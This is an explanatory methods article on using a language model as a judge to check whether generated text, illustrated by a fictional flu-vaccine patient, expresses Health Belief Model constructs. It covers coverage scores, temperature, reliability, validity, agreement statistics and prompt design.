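# Using a language model as a judge to check whether generated text expresses target constructs

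## How a language model labels text for constructs and how a coverage score is computed

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Researchers use these models to write material that would otherwise have to come from people, such as interviews, therapy sessions and a patient's replies in a medical consultation. Some researchers then use a second model, called an LLM judge, to check the result. They give the judge a list of constructs, the qualities that the text should express, and ask which parts of the text express each one. One construct might be a patient's sense of being at risk. Researchers can then compute a coverage score, which is the share of the listed constructs that the judge finds at least once.

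### Constructs and codebooks

Psychologists call such qualities constructs. A construct is a theoretical quality that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from what a person says or does. Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*, give the example of negative core beliefs, meaning overgeneralised judgments about oneself, other people or the world. A therapist has to infer from a client's words whether the client holds such a belief, whereas counting the pronouns in a transcript requires no such inference. Simons, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *From Traces to Measures*, compare a model's rating of an attitude or a value to an answer on a personality questionnaire, because the rating is at best a noisy indicator of the underlying construct.

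The constructs in the example below come from the Health Belief Model, which psychologists at the US Public Health Service developed in the 1950s to explain why people do or do not protect their health. Perceived susceptibility is a person's belief about their chance of catching a disease, and perceived severity is their belief about how serious it would be. Perceived benefits are the advantages the person sees in a protective step such as vaccination. Perceived barriers are whatever the person thinks stands in the way of that step, including unpleasant effects. These definitions follow *Understanding young adults’ perceptions regarding human papillomavirus vaccination*, an interview study. The full model also includes cues to action (prompts such as a doctor's advice) and self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to take the step), but research on flu vaccination often focuses on the first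 four constructs. *Health Belief Model in studies of influenza vaccination among health care workers*, a review of eleven studies, treats those four as the main dimensions.

A definition of one sentence leaves a lot of room for disagreement, so researchers write a codebook: a list of the constructs with definitions, examples and rules for what does and does not count. In Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026), in *Who Writes the Codebook?*, every entry has a label, a definition, an inclusion rule, an exclusion rule for near misses and a short example. An entry for the first construct might look like this:

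- Label: perceived susceptibility
- Definition: the speaker's belief about their own chance of catching flu
- Include: any view on how likely the speaker is to catch it, whether high or low
- Exclude: views on how bad the illness would be, which belong under severity
- Example: "I catch everything that goes round the office."

Human coders used codebooks long before language models existed. They agree on definitions, label the texts separately, then compare their labels and settle the differences. Anglin and colleagues note that this work is expensive and slow, and that coders get tired and drift in how they apply the rules. An LLM judge takes over the labelling step.

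People who generate text to express certain constructs need labels because the text may not contain those constructs. In *SIMAX*, Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated 3,388 conversations between clinicians and patients and fixed in advance how each clinician should behave, for instance how warm to be on a scale from 1 to 5 or how many empathic responses to give. They then used those targets as reference labels to test a separate system that codes clinical conversations. This saves much human labelling, but it depends on the dialogues containing what the prompt asked for. If the target was at least five empathic responses and the generator wrote two, a coding system that correctly counts two will be marked wrong.

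Researchers also use invented text for ethical reasons. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026), which tested 46 models, used synthetic interviews partly because the research team saw no ethical justification for collecting new testimony from affected populations only to test AI models. Researchers with field experience reviewed the transcripts over nine rounds before accepting them as realistic and varied enough. Few projects have enough expert time to review every batch of text this way, which makes an automatic check attractive.

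### From six replies to a score

Suppose a researcher prompts a model to play a patient talking to a doctor about the flu vaccine, and wants the replies to express all four beliefs. The patient gives six replies, which are fictional, though several resemble items from a survey of 1,444 Australian adults in *Using the health belief model to identify barriers to seasonal influenza vaccination* (Trent, Salmon and MacIntyre, 2021).

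The researcher first splits the text into utterances, the units to be labeled. An utterance is usually one speaker turn or one sentence, but here it is one reply. Tamme and colleagues split 668 real interviews into 13,166 units by keeping turns of up to 80 words whole and dividing longer ones at sentence boundaries. They fixed the units before giving the text to any model, so that two judges could not differ just because they had divided the text in different places.

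Next the judge receives the codebook, the utterances and an instruction. Tamme and colleagues instruct the model to assign every code whose inclusion rule the text satisfies and whose exclusion rule does not apply, and to return an empty list if no code fits. They sent the whole codebook with up to 60 units in each call. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) instead used a separate call for each code and message, so 3,149 messages and six codes took 18,894 calls. The six replies and four constructs would need one call with the first method and 24 with the second.

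Either way, the answers fill a label matrix, a table with one row per utterance and one column per construct. A cell is 1 if the judge finds the construct in the utterance and 0 otherwise.

| Reply | Susceptibility | Severity | Benefits | Barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "I saw a sign for the flu jab at the chemist's." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. "My neighbour had it last year." | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
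| 3. "I think the jab works, and I'd like to stay well this winter." | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. "The last one made me feel sick for two days." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5. "It would protect my granddaughter, but I can never get an appointment." | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6. "Let me think about it until next week." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Found at least once** | **1** | **0** | **1** | **1** |

Reply 5 has two labels and replies 1 and 6 have none, which is normal in this kind of coding. Reply 2 is harder to label because, without the doctor's question, a reader cannot tell whether the neighbour had the flu or the jab. Tamme and colleagues, who gave their models only the respondents' words, acknowledge that leaving out the interviewer's questions can obscure meaning. If the doctor had just asked whether the patient knew anyone who had caught flu, "it" would mean the illness, but the patient would still have expressed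 no view of their own risk. The remark may mean "so it could be me next", or it may be small talk. The codebook entry above does not settle the case. The cell would be 0 under a rule that excluded other people's illnesses and 1 under a rule that included illness close to the speaker.

A 0 should mean that the judge considered the construct and did not find it, but it can also mean that the judge's output was missing or unusable. Tamme and colleagues treated units that a model skipped as uncoded, and they point out that an empty assignment can therefore hide an output failure. Such failures are not always rare. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had a model check 210 short answers against lists of ten elements each and could not use the output for 30 of the answers. Zhu left those 30 out of the analysis. Filling in zeros would have recorded the elements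 as absent from those answers because of a formatting problem.

To get from the matrix to a verdict on the whole text, the researcher applies the any-utterance rule: a construct counts as present if at least one utterance carries its label. The coverage score is then the number of constructs present divided by the number of target constructs. With N utterances and K constructs, and with xᵢₖ for the cell in row i and column k,

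C = (1/K) · Σₖ maxᵢ xᵢₖ

where the maximum runs over the N utterances, and is 1 if the column contains any 1 and 0 if it contains none. For the simulated patient, C = (1 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3/4. The patient never touches on how bad flu would be, so severity is missing. Benefits and barriers each have two replies behind them. Susceptibility has only the neighbour, and without that one label the score would be 2/4.

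Coverage depends on the list of targets as well as the text. If the researcher had used all six constructs of the Health Belief Model, reply 1 would probably have counted as a cue to action, since Trent and colleagues measure that construct partly by asking whether people have seen pharmacy advertisements for the jab. Self-efficacy would have been missing, and coverage for the same conversation would have been 4/6, or 67%.

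Papers also differ in what they mean by "coverage". Tamme and colleagues use it for the share of units that receive at least one code. In the example, that is four of the six replies, again 67%, but it describes the rows of the matrix rather than its columns. A patient who talks only about barriers in every reply would score 100% on their measure and 25% on the one defined here.

*A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of much the same kind for simulated patients built for medical students' practical exams. A model turned each patient's background sheet into a yes/no checklist, with items such as whether the patient reports allergies. A judge then read all the patient's utterances and marked each item as mentioned or not. The score, called information recall, is the percentage of items mentioned. Recordings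 in which students played the patient scored about 44%, and simulated patients running on Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about 52%. Most of these items are plain facts, which are easier to spot than beliefs.

Such a score also depends on the other speaker. When Bonzi and colleagues lowered the simulated physician's performance level from 100% to 50%, information recall in the basic setup fell from 52% to 24%. Because a patient mostly answers questions, the missing severity column in the flu example might likewise mean only that the doctor never asked about severity.

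Some studies record more than whether a construct is present or absent. *Reasoning Is Not All You Need* (Chandra, Sriraman and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 2,284 generated mental health conversations partly on susceptibility, severity and benefits, with those results reported on a scale of 4. Bao and colleagues set target ranges for how often a behaviour should occur. Both approaches keep information that the any-utterance rule discards, but they require more of the labels.

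### Temperature

The judge generates its verdict as text, and text generation is partly random. At each step, the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software turns the logits into probabilities and draws a token at random according to them. Anglin and colleagues show a typical labeling prompt, which contains a definition of negative core beliefs, a question about whether a text reflects any, and an instruction to answer "yes" or "no", so that nearly all the probability falls on those two answers.

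Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. If token i has logit aᵢ and the temperature is T, then

p(i) ∝ exp(aᵢ/T)

which means that the software computes exp(aᵢ/T) for each token and divides by the sum over all tokens, so that the probabilities add up to 1. With two candidate verdicts only the difference between their logits matters. Suppose that for reply 2 and susceptibility the logit of "yes" is larger than that of "no" by 1.

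| Temperature | Odds of "yes" to "no" | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e¹ ≈ 2.7 to 1 | 73% / 27% |
| 0.5 | e² ≈ 7.4 to 1 | 88% / 12% |
| approaching 0 | grows without limit | 100% / 0% |

At a temperature of exactly zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead takes the token with the largest logit. Small numerical differences between runs can still change the output.

If the other 23 cells never change, running this judge many times at temperature 1 will give a coverage of 3/4 in about 73% of runs and 2/4 in the rest. The cell's flip rate, the share of repeated identical runs whose verdict differs from the majority verdict, is about 27%. Temperature has far less effect on clear cases. If the "yes" logit for reply 4 and barriers is 8 higher than the "no" logit, "yes" has a probability of 99.97% at temperature 1. Most of the variation therefore comes from borderline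 cells, and it changes the coverage score when no other reply is labeled "yes" for the construct.

This calculation applies to a judge that gives its verdict immediately. If the judge writes out its reasons first, it also samples each token of those reasons, and an early difference in wording can change the verdict.

Researchers have not settled on one temperature. Bonzi and colleagues set it to 0, as does *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*. Zhu left it at 1.0, the service's default. *Move by Move* (2026), a study of therapy transcripts, samples five answers from the judge for each turn and uses the majority label. A requested temperature does not always take effect, because some services don't accept the setting and some access routes don't pass it on. Tamme and colleagues requested temperature 1 in all their labelling runs, but the Anthropic models in their study ran on default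 sampling.

### Reliability, validity and error rates

Setting the temperature to zero would give the flu researcher a coverage of 3/4 nearly every time, but it would not make the neighbour's illness better evidence of what the patient believes. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is named after, rather than something that merely accompanies it. A judge that found susceptibility wherever a reply mentions another person would label replies 2 and 5 as susceptibility on every run, with perfect reliability but very little validity.

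Simons and colleagues argue that researchers should establish that a measure captures anything at all before asking whether it captures the intended construct. A measure must pass the first test to pass the second, but passing the first is only weak evidence that it will pass the second. Tamme and colleagues had eight models apply the same codebooks three times each. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the models agreed with their own earlier runs at between 0.78 and 0.91 on average, but with one another at only about 0.69. When two consistent judges give the same sentence different labels under the same rules, at least one is wrong, and their consistency doesn't show which.

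To check a model's labels, researchers need gold labels, which are reference labels they treat as correct. For *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, two expert coders labelled 120 emails independently and then settled their disagreements. Zhu avoided human coding by building each answer from known parts, so the elements it contained were already known. Researchers usually test programs that detect psychological constructs in text by comparing their output with human labels. In *Text Psychometrics*, Low, Mair and colleagues object that this is often almost the only test, whereas questionnaires have to pass several kinds of check.

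Gold labels let us measure two kinds of error separately. The false-accept rate is how often the judge marks a construct as present when the gold label is "absent", and the false-reject rate is how often it marks a construct as absent when the gold label is "present". These rates can differ greatly. Zhu's judge was wrong on 4.7% of its verdicts overall, but it accepted 10.4% of the absent elements and rejected only 0.1% of the present ones. Almost all of its errors were false accepts, so a coverage score from such a judge will tend to be too high.

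Suppose that two trained coders label the flu conversation and agree with the judge on every cell except the one for reply 2 and susceptibility, which they mark 0. The gold matrix then has four 1s and twenty 0s. The judge has accepted one of the twenty absent cells, a false-accept rate of 5%, and rejected none of the four present ones, so it is right on 23 of 24 cells. But the judge's labels give a coverage of 3/4 when the true coverage is 2/4, because under the any-utterance rule a single false 1 is enough to count a construct as covered.

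Raw agreement of 23/24, or 96%, flatters the judge in another way too. Most cells are 0, so two coders who scattered a few 1s at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. The judge assigns the label 1 to 5 of the 24 cells, and the coders assign it to 4. By chance, both would choose 1 with probability 5/24 × 4/24 ≈ 0.035 and both would choose 0 with probability 19/24 × 20/24 ≈ 0.660, so pₑ ≈ 0.694. With pₒ ≈ 0.958, kappa is 0.264/0.306, or about 0.86. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Tamme and colleagues report a related coefficient, Krippendorff's alpha, which they write as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Kappa can be written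 in the same form, here as 1 − 0.042/0.306 ≈ 0.86.

The meaning of a kappa depends on whose labels it compares. *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025) ran each of three models six times on one interview transcript and computed kappa for each model's 15 pairs of runs. A kappa between runs of the same model measures reliability, while a kappa between a judge and human coders measures how well the judge reproduces the coders' decisions.

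Kappa also depends on which cells are included. The value of 0.86 pools all four constructs. Calculated separately, kappa is 1 for benefits and 1 for barriers. It is undefined for severity because the judge and the coders both used only 0, which makes the formula zero divided by zero. For susceptibility, the construct that raises the coverage score from 2/4 to 3/4, the judge agrees with the coders no better than chance. They agree on five of six replies, but the coders never use the label, so chance agreement is also 5/6 and kappa is 0.

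## The main views on how far such scores can be trusted

The simulated flu patient scored 3/4 because the judge labelled a remark about a neighbour as expressing perceived susceptibility. Researchers who use LLM judges would disagree about how to handle that label. Some would tighten the codebook entry and set the temperature to zero. Others would run the judge ten times on the same question and count how often it gives each label. More sceptical researchers would investigate what in the text leads the judge to give this label. Researchers also disagree about whether one label, even a correct one, is enough to count a construct as covered.

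### The judge as a consistent coder

The case for trusting the judge starts with the fact that human coders tire and their standards drift. In *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025), the model and the human coders disagreed slightly more often over the last fifth of the documents, possibly because the coders had tired or drifted. A model that receives each text in a fresh call cannot drift this way, because nothing carries over from one text to the next.

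Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) give the fullest statement of this view in *GPT as a measurement tool*. Their software package, GABRIEL, sends a researcher's question about a text to one of OpenAI's GPT models and stores the answer in a spreadsheet. Its main virtue, they write, is that "it asks the same question, in the same way, of every datapoint". The definitions, settings and output format also stay fixed. They estimate that rating 100,000 sermons on ten attributes would cost between $43 and $1,083, depending on the model, against about $700,000 for human readers. In slides from May 2026, Asirvatham and colleagues point out that researchers can afford to code large collections repeatedly at such prices.

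Proponents of one view don't promise that a language model judge will give identical answers on every run, which they say no human could promise either. They want enough consistency for credible measurement. They also think the exact wording of a prompt matters little if the question is well posed, and they define most attributes in a sentence or two.

Others who share their confidence put more weight on the prompt. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, define a judge as one model combined with one carefully written prompt that contains the criteria, so changing the prompt creates a new judge. They set the temperature to 0 to make results as repeatable as possible, except when testing output formats. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) used the same setting, with a prompt based on a human-made codebook, to label about 10,500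 messages. So did *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), which labelled the behaviour-change techniques in model-written advice, a task close to checking a simulated patient.

However, a fixed standard can preserve mistakes in the codebook. Some qualitative researchers regard drift as a natural and even valuable part of coding, because coders come to understand the material better as they go. If the flu codebook wrongly counts other people's illnesses as susceptibility, a human team might notice the mistake after coding forty conversations, but a consistent judge will repeat it in every one.

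### The judge as a random rater

In *The Coin Flip Judge*, Yagubyan (2026) asks whether a judge gives the same answer when asked the same question several times, and treats the repeated calls as interchangeable raters. On this view, a single call is like one coder picked at random from a panel, and reporting only that coder's label hides what the others would have chosen. Tai, Bentley and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to interview coding by submitting their sample texts 160 times and treating each run as a new coder.

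This view has a good argument against a temperature of zero. In the flu example, the judge could easily have labelled the neighbour remark differently, but not the remark about feeling sick. At temperature zero, each remark gets the same label on every run, so the matrix no longer shows this difference. The text may strongly indicate a label that is always repeated, or the setting may have removed the alternatives. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), which labels habitual errors of thought, avoids zero for this reason.

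The remedy is to run the judge several times, take the majority label and report the split. For the neighbour remark, a majority of five runs would be "yes" about 88% of the time, compared with 73% for a single run. With more runs the figure approaches 100%, the same as at temperature zero. So if the judge answers immediately, voting with enough runs gives the same label as temperature zero, but the researcher also gets the vote count and can recheck cells where the vote was split, such as seven to three. If the judge writes out its reasons first, the two methods can give different labels, because a run at temperature zero follows only one line of reasoning.

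Repeated runs multiply the cost. *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (2026) used the majority label from five passes for 1,296 patient queries, but only one pass for another 8,000 because of the cost. Researchers also have to decide what to do when no label gets a majority. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) labelled each utterance three times and dropped those that received three different labels. Dropping utterances works when the labels are used to train a classifier, as they were there, but a coverage score requires a value for every cell.

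Yagubyan lists four problems with model judges: random variation between identical runs, systematic bias, sensitivity to the prompt's wording and the temperature, and disagreement between different judge models. Yagubyan doesn't claim that voting solves them all. Repeating an identical call reduces only the random variation, so a judge biased towards "yes" will still be biased in a majority vote.

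### The judge as an unvalidated instrument

Pita (2026) argues in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons* that agreement with trained coders shows that a model codes reliably, but does not establish construct validity. A judge can assign the right label for the wrong reason. Suppose it marks perceived susceptibility whenever a reply mentions catching flu. People who mention catching flu are often talking about their own risk, so the judge's labels would match the coders' on most replies across repeated runs. It would mislabel "You can't catch flu from the jab", but if the validation sample contains few such replies, the agreement score will barely fall.

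Pita gives the example of a robot and a boy who find an inscription in a cave. The robot notices the words about death and concludes that the inscription is a warning. The boy has learned that a warning turns the reader away from the dead, while a consecration keeps the bond with them, and he recognizes this text as a consecration. Even if the robot agreed with the boy about every inscription, its record wouldn't show whether it had applied his distinction. A better prompt doesn't settle this, because it may raise agreement either by getting the model to apply the theory or by leading it to a closer correlate of the construct. In Pita's view, the prompt is also part of the instrument, so rewording it can change what the judge measures.

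Pita proposes grain calibration, in which the researcher splits the construct into the components that its theory requires, asks a yes/no question about each, requires a quotation to support each answer, and combines the answers by a written rule. For susceptibility, the questions might be whether the reply mentions catching flu, whether it concerns the speaker's own chance, and whether it expresses a view of how large that chance is. The neighbour remark, read as being about flu, would get a yes on the first question and a no on the other two. Pita still uses human labels, fitting the weights in the rule to them and then checking the weights against the theory. The method is only for constructs whose components a theory defines in advance, and Pita thinks that simple constructs, such as whether a text is positive or negative, don't need it.

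Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, draw the same distinction by comparing a model's scores for submissions to a European consultation on AI with survey answers from the same organisations. Organisations stress different things to different audiences, so a model can score their text very consistently without measuring how concerned they are. They conclude that researchers who want to recover attitudes should validate the scores against an outside criterion, while those who study public communication may take the scores as a measure of what was expressed. Researchers who generate text usually need to show only that it expresses the belief, because there is no real patient whose questionnaire could be compared with the simulated replies. They still face Pita's problem, since a judge can also misread what a text expresses.

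Researchers also doubt the human coders who check the judge. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) rejects human consensus as ground truth and relies on experts who verify human and model codes blind. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) interprets the coders' disagreements more favourably. It reports that recent models and human coders tend to struggle with the same texts, so a label that differs from the human one may not be the model's error, and it recommends that researchers put their effort into the codebook. Pita objects to a similar inference in other work because, if coders and the model rely on the same surface cue, their shared errors will look just like errors caused by a hard task.

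Asirvatham and colleagues address the worry about wrong reasons by requiring a measurement to be "direct" as well as accurate. They test directness by deleting the passages about an attribute and rating what is left. If the rating stays high, the model was guessing from something else, such as the speaker's party. This is a stronger check than agreement, but it doesn't fully answer Pita. Deleting the neighbour remark would remove the susceptibility label, which would show that the judge relied on the remark but not that the remark expresses susceptibility.

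### What the score should count

Even with perfect labels, researchers would disagree about the any-utterance rule. In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations*, Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori (2026) argue for treating coverage as recall, the share of wanted items that turn up. Their system writes limitations of scientific papers, and an LLM judge compares these with a list taken from the papers and their peer reviews. They consider precision, the share of generated items that match the list, unreliable for this task because the list is incomplete, and an unmatched item may be a valid point that nobody had raised. Their formula has the same form as the formula for C above, with listed limitations in place of constructs and generated limitations in place of utterances.

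The argument applies even better to the flu patient, because the researcher chose the four beliefs and so knows which items to look for. If the patient also mentions a pharmacy sign, that is not a mistake, since real patients wander off the subject too.

*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) addresses nearly the same task and also has an incomplete list, but it reports both precision and coverage and treats them as lower bounds. It measures coverage within a fixed number of outputs, such as ten. Without this limit, a system that writes enough will eventually match most of the list. Likewise, a patient who gives sixty replies has ten times as many chances to trigger each label, rightly or wrongly, as one who gives six.

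Another objection is that presence comes in degrees. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, score each theme in a transcript as 0 if it is absent or wrongly applied, 1 if it is implicit or incomplete, and 2 if the speaker states it clearly and supports it. The flu patient might get 1 for susceptibility, 0 for severity and 2 each for benefits and barriers. The total is 5 out of 8, or 63%, compared with 75% under the any-utterance rule. A coder who thinks the neighbour remark is only a hint can score it 1. GABRIEL's ratings use a finer scale, from 0 to 100. Others, such as Bao and colleagues, count occurrences.

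One could also require one-to-one matching, so that a vague reply such as "Flu worries me" cannot count as both susceptibility and severity. Al Azher and colleagues describe their matches as one-to-one, but their formula lets a single generated limitation match several on the list. However, a strict one-to-one rule would drop one of the two correct labels from the patient's fifth reply.

Which score is better depends partly on its purpose. A yes/no score may be enough to show whether the generator omitted a belief, but it is much less useful for judging whether the patient expresses the belief clearly enough for a medical student to notice.

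### Where the views part

Many of these positions can be combined. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends both a low temperature and a majority vote over several answers. Tang and colleagues refine the codebook prompt against human labels, combine repeated runs by vote, and leave the final decisions to people. They state that agreement between runs does not establish correctness. A researcher can therefore take a vote over ten runs and still doubt that the judge measures the construct, and could also take a vote on each of Pita's component questions. Either kind of score is compatible with any view of the judge. However, identical answers at temperature zero do not show that the judge was sure.

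The remaining disagreements come down to six questions:

1. **How much do the wording and structure of the prompt change the labels?** Asirvatham and colleagues expect equivalent prompts to give nearly the same measurements. Pita holds that rewording can turn a judge that misses a construct into one that finds it too often.
2. **Does a temperature of zero give the same labels every time?** Researchers who choose it for consistency need this to be at least roughly true. Yagubyan maintains that some inconsistency remains.
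3. **Does temperature affect correctness, and do repeated runs help?** A vote might produce better labels, or it might only show which labels are unstable. Tang and colleagues value it mainly for finding unstable labels.
4. **Does one matching utterance show that a construct is present?** Coverage as recall depends on it. The alternatives ask for a clearer statement, more occurrences or a separate match for each construct.
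5. **Does agreement with human coders show that the judge measured the construct?** Pita says no, however high the agreement. Asirvatham and colleagues accept it as evidence of accuracy and test directness separately.
6. **Can researchers estimate the judge's errors and correct the coverage score?** The usual methods need labels that they can treat as correct. If coders and judge share a mistake, the correction will leave it in place. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* adds that some texts are ambiguous even after careful coding, and that statistical analysis should carry this ambiguity forward instead of treating it as ordinary error.

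## How much the wording and structure of the prompt change the labels

In *Introducing HALC*, Reich, Thoms and Schrimpf (2025) got very different labels from prompts that all came from one codebook. They wrote 1,512 prompts for two yes/no questions about German readers' comments: whether a comment discusses climate change, and whether it discusses either of two climate protest movements. The prompts differed in whether they used techniques such as giving the model a role, listing indicators or asking for reasons. Mistral NeMo, a small open model, labelled 100 comments with each prompt. Across all the tests, agreement with human labels ranged from worse than chance to fairly good. Asirvatham and colleagues, by contrast, expect two well-posed versions of a question to give nearly the same labels.

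Reich and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, which for two coders is the share of cells on which they differ. Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, which is how often two labels drawn at random from a pool of both coders' labels would differ. In the flu conversation, the judge and the trained coders differ on one of 24 cells, so Dₒ ≈ 0.042. The pool holds 48 labels, nine 1s and thirty-nine 0s, so Dₑ = 2 × 9 × 39/(48 × 47) ≈ 0.311. Alpha is then 1 − 0.042/0.311 ≈ 0.87, slightly higher than the kappa of 0.86 because drawing the second label without replacing the first raises Dₑ a little in such a small pool. Alpha also works with more than two coders and with missing labels, which helps when some of a model's answers are unusable. By a common convention, researchers can rely on labels with an alpha of at least 0.80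 and draw tentative conclusions from those between 0.67 and 0.80.

Only 41 of the 1,512 prompts reached 0.67, and none reached 0.80. The best prompt design for both questions together scored 0.71 on climate change and 0.74 on the movements. The best prompts for each question separately scored 0.76 and 0.78, a gain of about two comments in every 100 on each question. A design that works for one construct therefore looks like a reasonable start for another, at least when the two are as closely related as these.

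Factors other than the prompt also mattered. When Reich and colleagues replaced the trained coders' labels with labels they had negotiated among themselves, alpha rose by 0.10 on average, about as much as the most helpful prompting technique added. The choice of model can matter even more. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* gave one standard prompt to all 46 model configurations, which had to pick the main need in each of 150 synthetic refugee interviews from nine categories. Each configuration coded every interview seven times, and the most frequent code counted. Alpha ranged from 0.17 to 0.92, and 32 of the 46 configurations reached 0.80. Mistral NeMo is far weaker than the best of these models, so the spread in the HALC tests may overstate how much wording matters for a current judge. The effect is still not negligible, since templates with the same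 meaning can change even a majority verdict, as the next section describes.

### Names, definitions and rules

A judge given only a construct's name has to rely on the word's ordinary meaning. It could then count the patient's remark that the last jab "made me feel sick for two days" as "severity" as well as "barriers", and the simulated patient could score 4/4 without ever mentioning how bad flu would be. If the prompt's definition limits severity to flu itself, the remark counts only as "barriers".

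Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026), in *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*, tested how much additions to the prompt help. Four models labelled 263 comments in which computer science students explained whether a piece of code was vulnerable to attack. The models applied nine codes, such as whether a comment mentions a possible exploit. Each prompt added something to the previous one, following the order in which a human team would refine its codebook.

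| Added to the prompt | Mean kappa with human annotators |
|---|---|
| Task description and code names only | 0.37 |
| Definitions, with an example for each code | 0.42 |
| Other annotators' labels on other comments | 0.35 |
| Similar comments with opposite labels, explained | 0.42 |

The definitions helped a little, but Camporese and colleagues contradict themselves on whether the gain is statistically significant. They call it the only significant gain, but its p-value of 0.037 is above the threshold of 0.017 that they set to correct for multiple comparisons. By that threshold, only the last step is significant (p = 0.004). That step is hard to interpret because they also left out the comments on which the human annotators had disagreed. The models differed more than the prompts did. With the final prompt, mean kappa was 0.26 for GPT-5 and 0.61 for Qwen3-Max.

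Many of these codes have names that nearly define them, such as "Variable/Method identifiers are mentioned". Definitions may help more with a term like "perceived susceptibility", which has a technical meaning. In the HALC tests, the most helpful technique was to split the definition into indicators and ask about each one. For example, the prompt asked separately about the causes of climate change, its effects, measures against it and so on, instead of asking whether a comment discusses climate change. This raised alpha by 0.11 on average. Forty of the 41 acceptable prompts used the technique, while about 18 would be expected to if it made no difference. Pita's component questions have the same form, though Pita derives them from a theory.

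Reich and colleagues recommend describing what counts and avoiding negations, but they used exclusion rules themselves when they applied their method to party manifestos. They turned the warnings for human coders into strict prohibitions and then added a list of topics to exclude. They don't report alpha without these rules, so the rules' effect on alpha is unknown. One of their prompt variants, "detailed with limitations", lowered alpha by 0.19, but this is weak evidence about exclusion rules because they used the variant only for the question about protest movements, where it was much the same as asking for a single overall decision.

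A judge may not follow a rule even when the prompt states it. Under the manifesto prompt, models were supposed to answer 0 when a sentence discussed the nation's values without an explicit link to migrants or borders. In the American manifestos, they still often labelled general talk of national values and diversity as migration, and only about half of the sentences they labelled this way had the same label in the human coding. Under the humanitarian codebook, if discrimination keeps someone from medical care, the need is inclusion, not medical treatment. Six of the 14 models that the research team examined closely did poorly on such interviews and tended to code the service that the person had been denied. The flu codebook's boundary cases therefore need a separate check, because a judge can ignore a rule and still have good average agreement.

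### Examples

An example in the prompt shows the judge how a definition applies to actual speech. It can also make the judge apply the construct too narrowly. For instance, a judge given the example "I catch everything that goes round the office" may label text by whether it mentions offices and colds. Borderline examples should help more than obvious ones, because the judge rarely needs an example to label obvious cases correctly.

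There is little evidence on how much the prompt changes the labels. In the security study, adding a whole spreadsheet of other annotators' labels to the prompt lowered mean kappa from 0.42 to 0.35, and GPT-5 marked every comment as mentioning a variable or method. With explained pairs of similar comments that had opposite labels, mean kappa was again 0.42, but on the easier set of comments. A few chosen pairs with explanations may work better than many unexplained labels, but the design doesn't separate the effect of the examples from that of the easier comments.

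If the researcher gives the same example sentences to the model that plays the patient and to the judge, the patient may paraphrase them and the judge may recognise the paraphrase. Coverage would then be high because both prompts contained the same examples. Using different examples in the two prompts avoids this.

### One call for all constructs or one call each

Suppose each entry in the flu codebook takes 100 tokens and the general instructions take 150. A single call covering all six replies and four constructs uses 550 tokens of instructions. One call per reply uses 3,300 in total. One call for each reply and construct, with only that construct's entry, uses 6,000. If each of those 24 calls includes the whole codebook, the total is 13,200. The difference is trivial for a few conversations, but for thousands it may be enough to determine the choice of design.

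Separate calls also remove information about the other constructs. If the prompt contains only the susceptibility entry, the judge has nothing to indicate that "Flu would finish me off" fits better under severity. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one call for this reason in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*. They labelled teachers' instructions for 214 chatbots, and several of their rules distinguished between neighbouring codes, so the judge needed all the codes in one prompt.

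The drawback of a joint call is that one label can affect another, because a language model writes its answer from left to right and everything it has written influences what comes next. After marking susceptibility as present, it may mark severity as present too because the first answer was yes, or as absent because it has already counted the sentence towards susceptibility. *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that would fit the first pattern. In 19 of its 38 scripted conversations, the user ended by asking a voice assistant for its continuing presence, for instance to "check in on me every day". In the other 19, the user asked it to take on a role such as therapist. One judge call scored each reply for both kinds of commitment, and it marked each kind as present in 58% of spoken replies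 and 63% of written ones. These rates exceed 50%, so the judge must have marked each kind of commitment as present in some replies to users who had asked for the other.

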